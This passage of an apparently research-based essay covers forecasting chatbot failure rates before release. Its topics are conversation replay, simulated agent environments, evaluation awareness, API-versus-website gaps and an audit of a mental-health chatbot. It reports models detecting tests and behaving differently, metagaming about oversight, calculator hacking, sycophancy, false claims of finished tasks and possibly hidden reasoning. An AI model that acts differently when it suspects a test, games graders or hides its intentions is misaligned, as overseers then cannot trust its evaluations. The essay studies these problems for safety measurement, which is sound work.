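traffic error = replayed rate on old conversations / replayed rate on new conversations

environment error = replayed rate on new conversations / actual rate

Suppose the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, a replay on the new conversations gives 20, and the actual rate is 15. The traffic error is 0.5 (10/20) and the environment error is about 1.33 (20/15). The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is two-thirds of the actual rate, whereas the traffic error alone would have made it half.

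For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. If they are right, the next forecasts should have far fewer large errors, which is easy to check.

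Traffic errors may also be reducible. The researchers sampled old conversations from several weeks, hoping to cover seasonal variation, but later analysis suggested that the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

Agents are harder to test this way because their environment must be simulated too. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and a company can't run an unreleased model on live systems to find out whether it damages them. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using the company's coding agent, Codex, then showed a GPT-5.4 detector a real and a simulated continuation and asked it which was real. When the model inventing the responses had little information, the simulation fooled the detector 11.6% of the time. When that model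 could also see the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions this way produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. That test covers only the environment, and a forecast for a new coding model would also have to account for staff giving it new kinds of work.

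### Evaluation awareness

A model's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment if the model recognises the test and acts differently because of it. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in three ways, using conversations produced with GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from real use or a test. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also looked for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario itself.

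| | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A request to rate the urgency of a message from 1 to 5 would probably also look like a test, unless the product is designed to rate urgency.

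Replayed conversations avoid most of these clues because real people wrote the messages. But in December 2026 OpenAI warned that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a replay as artificial, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to spot.

Recent models often consider, without being prompted, whether they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a post of December 2, 2026, AISI reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Because this figure comes from a test, it doesn't measure how often the model suspects it is being tested when it talks with ordinary users.

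A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always make a forecast less accurate. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the environment. An unusual task, such as a request to retrain the model itself, may make a model suspicious. If real users send the same task, the model will be just as suspicious in deployment, so the test is still representative. A fake-looking tool response occurs only in the test, so any suspicion it causes can make the test less representative.

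To separate these, Souly and colleagues took real coding tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reran them in a simulated environment. Three Claude models, none still current, then tried to pick the simulated version from pairs of records. The best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But even in the same environment, the models could still distinguish scenarios designed to offer an opportunity for sabotage from ordinary work, so a realistic environment does not stop unusual requests from standing out.

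### Recognising a test and behaving differently because of it

Forecasts would still be accurate for a model that always recognises tests but behaves the same way regardless. Finding out whether recognition changes behaviour takes a separate experiment. The best one so far is part of the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), in which models respected warnings more often in production than in a test. The study gave six models long tasks containing warnings and matched the test cases with similar moments in real use of Codex.

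All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. People usually worry about the opposite, that models will behave better when they notice a test.

The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read. Models that guessed prompt injection may have ignored the genuine warning because they mistook it for an attack.

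Those two figures alone could be misleading, because the purpose may have been easier to guess in the easier cases. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose and telling it a wrong one each changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This is strong evidence that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose can change its behaviour, though the study covers only one kind of test, and the real and test cases match only approximately.

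So researchers can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that a model always does a bit worse in real use. If the health assistant treats the urgency ratings as a test of whether it misses emergencies, it might rate everything as more urgent than it would for a real user. If it treats them as a test of whether it causes wasted hospital visits, it might rate everything as less urgent. The researcher's comparison of tones is partly protected from this distortion because she sends each message separately, so the model has no other version to compare it with. That doesn't protect her estimate of how often the assistant misses emergencies. She could repeat part of the probe with different stated purposes and measure how much the ratings change.

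Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports a partial measure of how test awareness influences behaviour. According to cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator model with access to the tested model's internal activations reviewed each record of an automated audit. A judge then scored how far any awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. Scores were high enough to indicate this influence in 43% of records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

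cheema objects that this gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A choice shaped by awareness could be a small change in wording or a decision not to steal a password. The objection is fair, and it applies to anyone trying to turn the audit's results into a forecast. They would need to know how the model acts in the same situation when it doesn't suspect a test.

Some evidence comes from Petri, an open-source audit tool in which one language model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools, while another scores the tested model's behaviour. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to be more realistic and added a filter for implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, which suggests that awareness had not been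 distorting the rates much. However, the models may still have suspected a test without saying so.

Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the new, more realistic scenarios, probably because the opportunities came later, among mundane material, and the models overlooked them. A lower score in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the model missed an opportunity to act.

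### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't usually get a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll, two of the OpenAI researchers, tested a substitute, the WildChat collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

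The predictions were better than one might expect from data two or three years old. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates was 0.65. But the margin of error was wide, with 95% of predictions falling within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. In Williams and colleagues' version of the comparison, which covered three models, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

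WildChat was also somewhat useful for comparing models. For each kind of failure, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by its rate in WildChat and in real traffic, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but a company choosing between two similar models would want higher accuracy.

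Replaying the public data revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in deployment, although conversations from 2023 could not have contained it. A replay can reveal faults peculiar to a new model as long as the old messages create situations where those faults can occur.

Agentic failures were much harder to predict. For the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agentic work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Conversations like these give a model few chances to lie about a long task. The errors were measured against ChatGPT traffic, so they could be larger for a purely agentic product.

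Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, and some of the graders relied on it to judge whether a model had knowingly misled the user. Without the reasoning, the average error for the dishonesty-related failures rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can check many false statements against the tool results, but it can't easily tell from a confident answer that the model had doubts.

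### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models across four companies. They took the models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores. For those eleven, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a rank correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

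This is odd, because Petri uses invented, multi-turn scenarios to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight, while WildChat mostly contains short, everyday requests.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two methods. Ordinary conversations may reveal a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations. If so, cheap tests on everyday messages would provide some evidence about rare and serious failures. Alternatively, common faults such as made-up facts or poorly judged refusals may account for much of a model's Petri score. In that case the methods agree because both measure general quality, and neither ranking provides much evidence about serious misbehaviour.

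They don't know which explanation is right. The second seems safer to assume for now, because newer models tended to do better on both measures, and any two scores that improve with each generation will correlate, whatever they measure. To tell the two apart, someone could score Petri's serious failures alone and see whether the WildChat ranking still matches, ideally among models released at about the same time.

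The judge might also be biased towards models from its own company. Replacing it with OpenAI's older o3 barely changed the order, but o3 could have the same bias. A judge from another developer would be a better check. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some model names on the published Petri chart from the models' release dates.

### What the forecasts leave out

A forecast can accurately predict what a grader flags and still be wrong about how often the model fails. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after each release, so a mistake that the graders made both times would not appear as a forecasting error. Such mistakes matter most when failures are rare. GPT-5.4's measured rate for self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000 replies. If the grader flagged 2 acceptable replies in every 100,000, more than half of the measured failures would not be real. To estimate how often the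 grader is wrong, people would have to check a sample of flagged replies and a sample of unflagged ones.

Graders that look for dishonesty also depend on models reasoning openly. If later models write down less of their reasoning or learn to hide their intentions, the measured rate could fall while the behaviour stays the same.

The method can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI says that its simulation can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and by the rule of three, even a million replies without a failure would leave a rate as high as 3 per million plausible. The audit for new kinds of failure has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues designed it to detect anything above about 3 cases per 100,000 replies, assuming that it never misses a failure that appears ten times in the sample. Their evidence for that sensitivity is a single, fairly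 common failure, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which the audit would have caught.

For the health assistant, random sampling would waste most of the replays. Suppose one conversation in 500 involves urgent symptoms, and the new model gives bad advice in 5% of those. In 100,000 random replays, the researcher would expect 200 relevant conversations and 10 failures, so chance could easily put her estimate off by a third. If she searched a million recorded conversations for the 2,000 relevant ones and replayed only those, she would expect 100 failures and a typical error of about 10%. She could then multiply the failure rate in those conversations by 1/500 to get the overall rate, 10 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures. But this method works only if her search finds the relevant conversations, and the ones it misses may be those where a calm user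 mentions a symptom in passing.

Old conversations also can't contain requests for features that didn't exist. If the next version of the assistant accepts photographs of rashes, no recorded message will include one, so a replay can't test how the model handles them. The same is true if people begin to trust a better model with more serious problems. OpenAI's sample also left out conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, business accounts, and everyone who had not allowed the company to use their data. People may well choose a temporary chat for the things that worry them most.

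Only developers have the best data, so the company that benefits from a favourable forecast is usually the only one able to make it. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a rough check on failures in ordinary chat. Developers could help by comparing newer public collections with their private traffic and publishing how well they match.

Finally, the simulation stops after one reply, which no user reads. Even if a forecast of 10 dangerous replies per 100,000 were exactly right, we would not know whether those users went to bed, rang a friend or had already called an ambulance.

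## Checking the released product against the forecast

After the new version of the health assistant is released, the researcher can check her forecast. Suppose she predicted that it would wrongly tell users with urgent symptoms to wait in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. She has to count that failure in real use with the same grader, as OpenAI did when it checked its forecasts for ChatGPT. If she also sends her own test messages, it matters whether she sends them through the product or the API.

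### How the chat product differs from the API

Wang and colleagues compared the API and website answers of seven systems: two GPT models in ChatGPT, three Claude models, and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash. All have since been superseded. The researchers put the questions from nine benchmarks to each system five times by each route between March and May 2026. API answers were 3.4 points more accurate on average. Every system did worse on the website, with average gaps of 1.9 to 4.6 points. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a statistically significant difference, and the API did better in 40 of those.

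The largest average gap, 11.9 points, was on the sycophancy test, which presents a personal conflict from Reddit twice, the second time with the moral situation reversed. A model counts as sycophantic if it sides with the writer both times.

| | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic on the website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 33.2% |
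| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 31.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 29.4% |

API tests of Haiku would have predicted half as much sycophancy as its users got. GPT-5.3 Instant ranked last through the API but third on the website, mostly because the other systems did worse there. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.5, close to the average of 0.52 across all nine benchmarks.

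Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the website's behaviour by changing the API's settings. Adding publicly circulated system prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent from run to run as the website's, but hardly changed the gap in accuracy. Accuracy stayed the same on the two benchmarks where they varied the randomness of the output, and changing the amount of reasoning rarely mattered. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could still explain part of the gap. The website may also run a different version of the model or route some requests elsewhere, but outsiders can't check either possibility.

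Either the API or the ChatGPT website can score higher. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, also tested GPT-5.3 Instant, but as logged-out users of ChatGPT. With web search off, the website did slightly worse than the API on questions from a social-bias benchmark. Wang and colleagues, using paid accounts and questions from the same benchmark, had found the website slightly better. Turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, compared with a difference of 2 or 3 points between the API and the website. A researcher who doesn't record whether search was on could easily mistake its effect for a difference between the API and the website.

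A model's behaviour through the API and in the released product can differ even more in longer conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT. It also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT than through the API.

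In the product, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o. Judged by the API results alone, the improvement would have looked about twice as large. These figures are rough, since each model had 14 conversations in the product and 14 through the API, but the API versions tested are ones OpenAI provides specifically for studying how its chat models behave. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API version again two months later, its behaviour had reversed, so even a careful comparison can be out of date within months.

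*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports a gap on questionnaires too. Seven models gave less hostile answers through the API than through their chat interfaces, although one might expect the consumer product to have the stronger safeguards.

These differences vary too much for the researcher to correct an API result by subtracting a standard amount. She could instead rerun a random sample of the questions from her API test in the health assistant itself and measure the gap.

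### The argument over an election test

A similar problem led to a public dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, asked seven chatbots questions that voters commonly type into Google. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers given in October about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

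Anthropic objected that the nonprofit ran some of its tests through an API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The nonprofit replied that a separate internal study had found Claude's API and web answers comparable. Neither NPR nor Gardner gives figures for that study, so readers can't tell how many questions it covered or how large a difference it could have missed.

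Both sides could be right. In 2024, when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported on a similar test through APIs, Anthropic said that a pop-up sending voters to a nonpartisan website would not appear in the API. If the API also lacked such a safeguard in 2026, Claude's answers could have been equally inaccurate there and on Claude's website, but people using the website would also have been shown a better source. A pop-up doesn't correct the answer beside it, though. In an example NPR saw, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, and a voter in a hurry might not click through to check.

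The nonprofit could largely settle the matter by asking the same questions through the API and the website on the same day, recording everything a user would see, and publishing both error rates. If Claude's true error rates were 33% through the API and 23% on the website, asking about 310 questions through each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

An API test can still be the right test for some claims, such as claims about apps built on the API. In 2024 Meta called the results for its Llama 2 model "meaningless" because the public used a different product, Meta AI. Proof News pointed out that developers build their own apps on model APIs, so voters may get the same answers without knowing which model produced them.

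### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Even a test of the right product uses questions the researcher chose, whereas an audit samples what users actually wrote. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, and also ran its model on four published benchmarks. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth has received research funding from it.

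The benchmarks compared Ash's model with six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash:

- **Questions about suicide.** Ash's model answered 11% of them directly, against 19% to 68% for the others. This isn't clearly safer. When the question was which online resources are best for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash's model answered directly 25% of the time and the others at least 74%.
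- **Requests about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs.** Ash's model gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time and the others 17.2% to 52.0%. Adding "This is for a presentation" raised Ash's rate to 12.3%.
- **Plainly unsafe requests, and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards over several turns.** Nearly every reply from every model passed these two benchmarks, so they couldn't distinguish between the models.

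In the product, a separate classifier also scans what users write and shows a banner with crisis resources if it detects a risk of suicide or self-injury. For the audit, the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the model flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

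| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Classifier had also detected | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| User got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

In September, one flag from the judge in four readings was enough to send a conversation for review. That produced more false alarms than the psychologists could handle, so in December the researchers required three flags. The stricter rule doesn't explain why December had no failures, because the judge had flagged each of September's three failures at least three times. But if those failures had fallen at random among the 80 confirmed conversations, all three would have been in September about one time in six, so the lack of failures in December is little evidence that Ash improved.

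All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of a conversation. Another agreed to contact someone, but Ash didn't give a hotline. The third wanted to cut herself but said in her feedback that she felt much better after talking to Ash. She had received crisis resources a week before this conversation and got them again three days after it. Stamatis and colleagues rightly counted her conversation as a failure under their rule, but it may have helped her more than a poor reply with a hotline number, which would have passed.

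The audit also found language that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user used a private code of shapes and colours to describe self-harm and how close she was to it. When she later used only the code, the classifier missed it, but Ash's model recognised it and gave her crisis resources.

### No misses in 600 conversations

An audit that reviews only flagged conversations can't detect what the judge misses. Stamatis and colleagues therefore gave clinicians 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without showing them the judge's or the classifier's results. Six of the 600 involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

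The rule of three gives an upper bound on the share of all conversations in which a user at risk gets no crisis resources:

3/600 = 0.5%

This sounds reassuring, but only 1% of the sample was at risk. A product that never gave anyone crisis resources would therefore fail in only about 1% of conversations. For users at risk, the sample contains six trials without a failure, too few for the 3/n shortcut, so the bound is

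1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 39%

The sample alone can't rule out that Ash fails more than a third of the people who need crisis resources. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 at-risk conversations without a miss. At the rate in this sample, clinicians would have to read 30,000 random conversations to find that many.

The full audit provides better evidence about users at risk, but its headline failure rate of 0.38% is hard to interpret. The rate is 3 failures out of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, and the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those. The paper's methods section defines the main measure as the share of *confirmed* at-risk conversations without crisis resources. Dividing by the 80 that the psychologists confirmed gives 3.75%. That figure is probably too high for at-risk users in general, because the classifier had missed all 80.

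If 1% of the 20,000 conversations were at risk, as in the blinded sample, there were about 200 at-risk conversations, and three failures would be roughly 1.5% of them. This assumes that the judge found every failure. Stamatis and colleagues think the judge might plausibly detect as few as 54% of at-risk conversations, so they divide the three failures by 0.54, which gives about 5.5. But if a hint is too subtle for the judge to detect, Ash may miss it too, so the judge could miss a larger share of failures than of at-risk conversations in general.

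The researcher could run into the same difficulty with the health assistant. Suppose it has a million conversations in its first month, and a judge flags 4,000 as possibly containing bad advice about urgent symptoms. Clinicians check 400 of these at random and confirm 10 failures. That implies about 100 failures among the flagged conversations, or 10 per 100,000 conversations overall, exactly as she forecast. The clinicians also check 2,000 of the 996,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing. By the rule of three, those could still contain

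3/2,000 × 996,000 ≈ 1,500 failures

which is 15 times as many as she has found. The audit supports her forecast only if the judge misses very little.

She could narrow this range with a crude search for any mention of a symptom. If the search returns 50,000 conversations, including all 4,000 that the judge flagged, the clinicians can draw their sample of 2,000 from the other 46,000. If they find no failures in that sample, the range would extend to only 69 more failures, provided the search returns every conversation with an urgent symptom.

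### Why the benchmark and audit rates can't be subtracted

It is tempting to compare the 6.2% of harmful replies on the benchmark with the 0.38% of failures in the audit and conclude that Ash is 16 times safer in real use than in tests. But the two rates count different things:

| | Benchmark | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A reply contains harmful material | A user at risk gets no crisis resources |
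| Divided by | Replies to 30 prompts, repeated 100 times each | Conversations that the judge flagged |
| System | The model alone, through an API | The product, with its classifier and banner |

A reply that gives a hotline number along with advice on hiding an eating disorder could fail the benchmark and pass the audit. So neither the difference between the rates nor their ratio measures how well the benchmark predicted real use. The researchers could measure that by applying the benchmark's definition of a harmful reply to a sample of real conversations about the same subjects.

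The comparison with other models has a similar limitation. Ash's model did better than the general-purpose models on most benchmark categories, but all the models ran without their products' safeguards. Only Ash had an audit, so the study can't show whether people at risk would fare better with Ash than with ChatGPT.

### What an audit misses

An audit includes only the people whose conversations the company may use. The audit of Ash covered users who had agreed to share their data for research, and they may trust the product more than others do. The researchers also required at least three messages, so they would have missed someone who wrote once, got a bad reply and closed the app, leaving only two.

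Conversations also rarely record what happened to the user afterwards. If the health assistant tells a man with chest pain to rest and he never writes again, he may have recovered, gone to hospital or died. A second message saying he feels better would make the advice look good, even if he had a heart attack later that night.

Graders find only the kinds of failure their instructions cover. The Ash audit looked only for suicidal thoughts and self-injury, but on the benchmark Ash's model gave harmful replies to 8.4% of requests about eating disorders and 9.9% about drugs, compared with 0.4% about self-harm. These rates don't measure how often Ash fails real users, but they are a good reason to audit its conversations about eating disorders and drugs next. Stamatis and colleagues say this would need new instructions for the judge and new checks by clinicians.

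### Measuring what happens to users

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a randomly chosen group first and keeps everyone else on the old one, much as OpenAI did when it A/B tested the GPT-4o update. That test measured whether people liked the model, but the researcher would have to measure whether people with urgent symptoms got care in time. She should assign whole users rather than single conversations, so nobody switches versions halfway through an illness.

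An experiment with an AI voter guide came closer to measuring decisions, though the guide was a research tool, not a released product. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that, among 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, those who used the guide stated a stronger intention to vote than a comparison group and chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences. These results are better evidence of benefit than the users' high ratings of the guide's accuracy, but people who intend to vote don't always do so.

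Follow-up surveys can reach people after they have acted. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written articles or conversations with a research chatbot could protect people against election misinformation. They surveyed 5,432 registered voters shortly before the 2024 US election and 4,385 (81% as many) in the week after it. The second survey let them check whether any effect lasted past election day.

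Stamatis and colleagues cite a 2025 study that followed users of Ash, a released product, and reported that their depression and anxiety decreased. Two of the study's four authors also work for Slingshot. People often start using a mental-health app when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel better a few weeks later without it. A study like this therefore needs a comparison group to show whether the app caused the improvement.

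To detect a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of people with urgent symptoms who wait before seeking care, a follow-up survey about the health assistant would need about 580 answers, as many as the researcher's role-playing study. If 30% of people reply, she has to contact about 1,930 users with urgent symptoms. If one conversation in 500 involves such symptoms, finding those users takes nearly a million conversations. Since the replies may leave out the worst cases, she should try to confirm at least some outcomes from medical records, with the users' consent.

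Incident reports are the easiest way to learn about serious harm. In summer 2025, news stories described people whose long conversations with chatbots had contributed to delusions or self-harm, and some families sued. Kirgis and colleagues cite these reports as one reason for their tests. A transcript of such a conversation proves that a failure can occur, and researchers can use it as realistic material for a new probe.

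Counts of reports are much weaker evidence about failure rates. If reports about the health assistant double after a release, the new version may be worse, the number of users may have doubled, or a news story may have prompted people to report old problems. Few reports can also mean that users don't know where to send them or never realised the advice was bad.

The researcher can still use the reports to check her audit. Suppose clinicians confirm 50 reported cases of dangerous advice, and the judge had flagged only 30 of those conversations. The judge missed 40% of the failures that users noticed, so her audit is probably undercounting. The clinicians can also look for anything the 20 missed cases have in common, such as a symptom the user mentioned only in passing.

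### Who can run these checks

Only the company can randomly assign its users to different versions of the product, draw a random sample of all their conversations, or contact the people who had a particular kind of conversation. It also knows when it changed the model or the system prompt. Without those dates, an outsider who sees failures rise in March can't tell whether the product or its users changed.

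Outsiders can test the product from the user's side. Wang and colleagues released a tool that automatically sends prompts through chat websites, although a company's terms of service may forbid its use. They limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours. At that pace, 200 pairs of calm and frightened messages would take about eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy every message into ChatGPT by hand. Outsiders can also recruit their own panels, ask users to donate conversations, and collect incident reports, but they can't easily estimate how often a rare failure occurs among all users.

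Anyone can rerun the public benchmark prompts from the Ash study, but the company's own audit of conversations is harder to check. The conversations contain people's accounts of suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so the researchers have good reason not to publish them. Slingshot could instead let independent clinicians draw their own random sample, read it under confidentiality, and publish their counts. Until that happens, outsiders can check the arithmetic behind the three failures but can't verify that there were only three.
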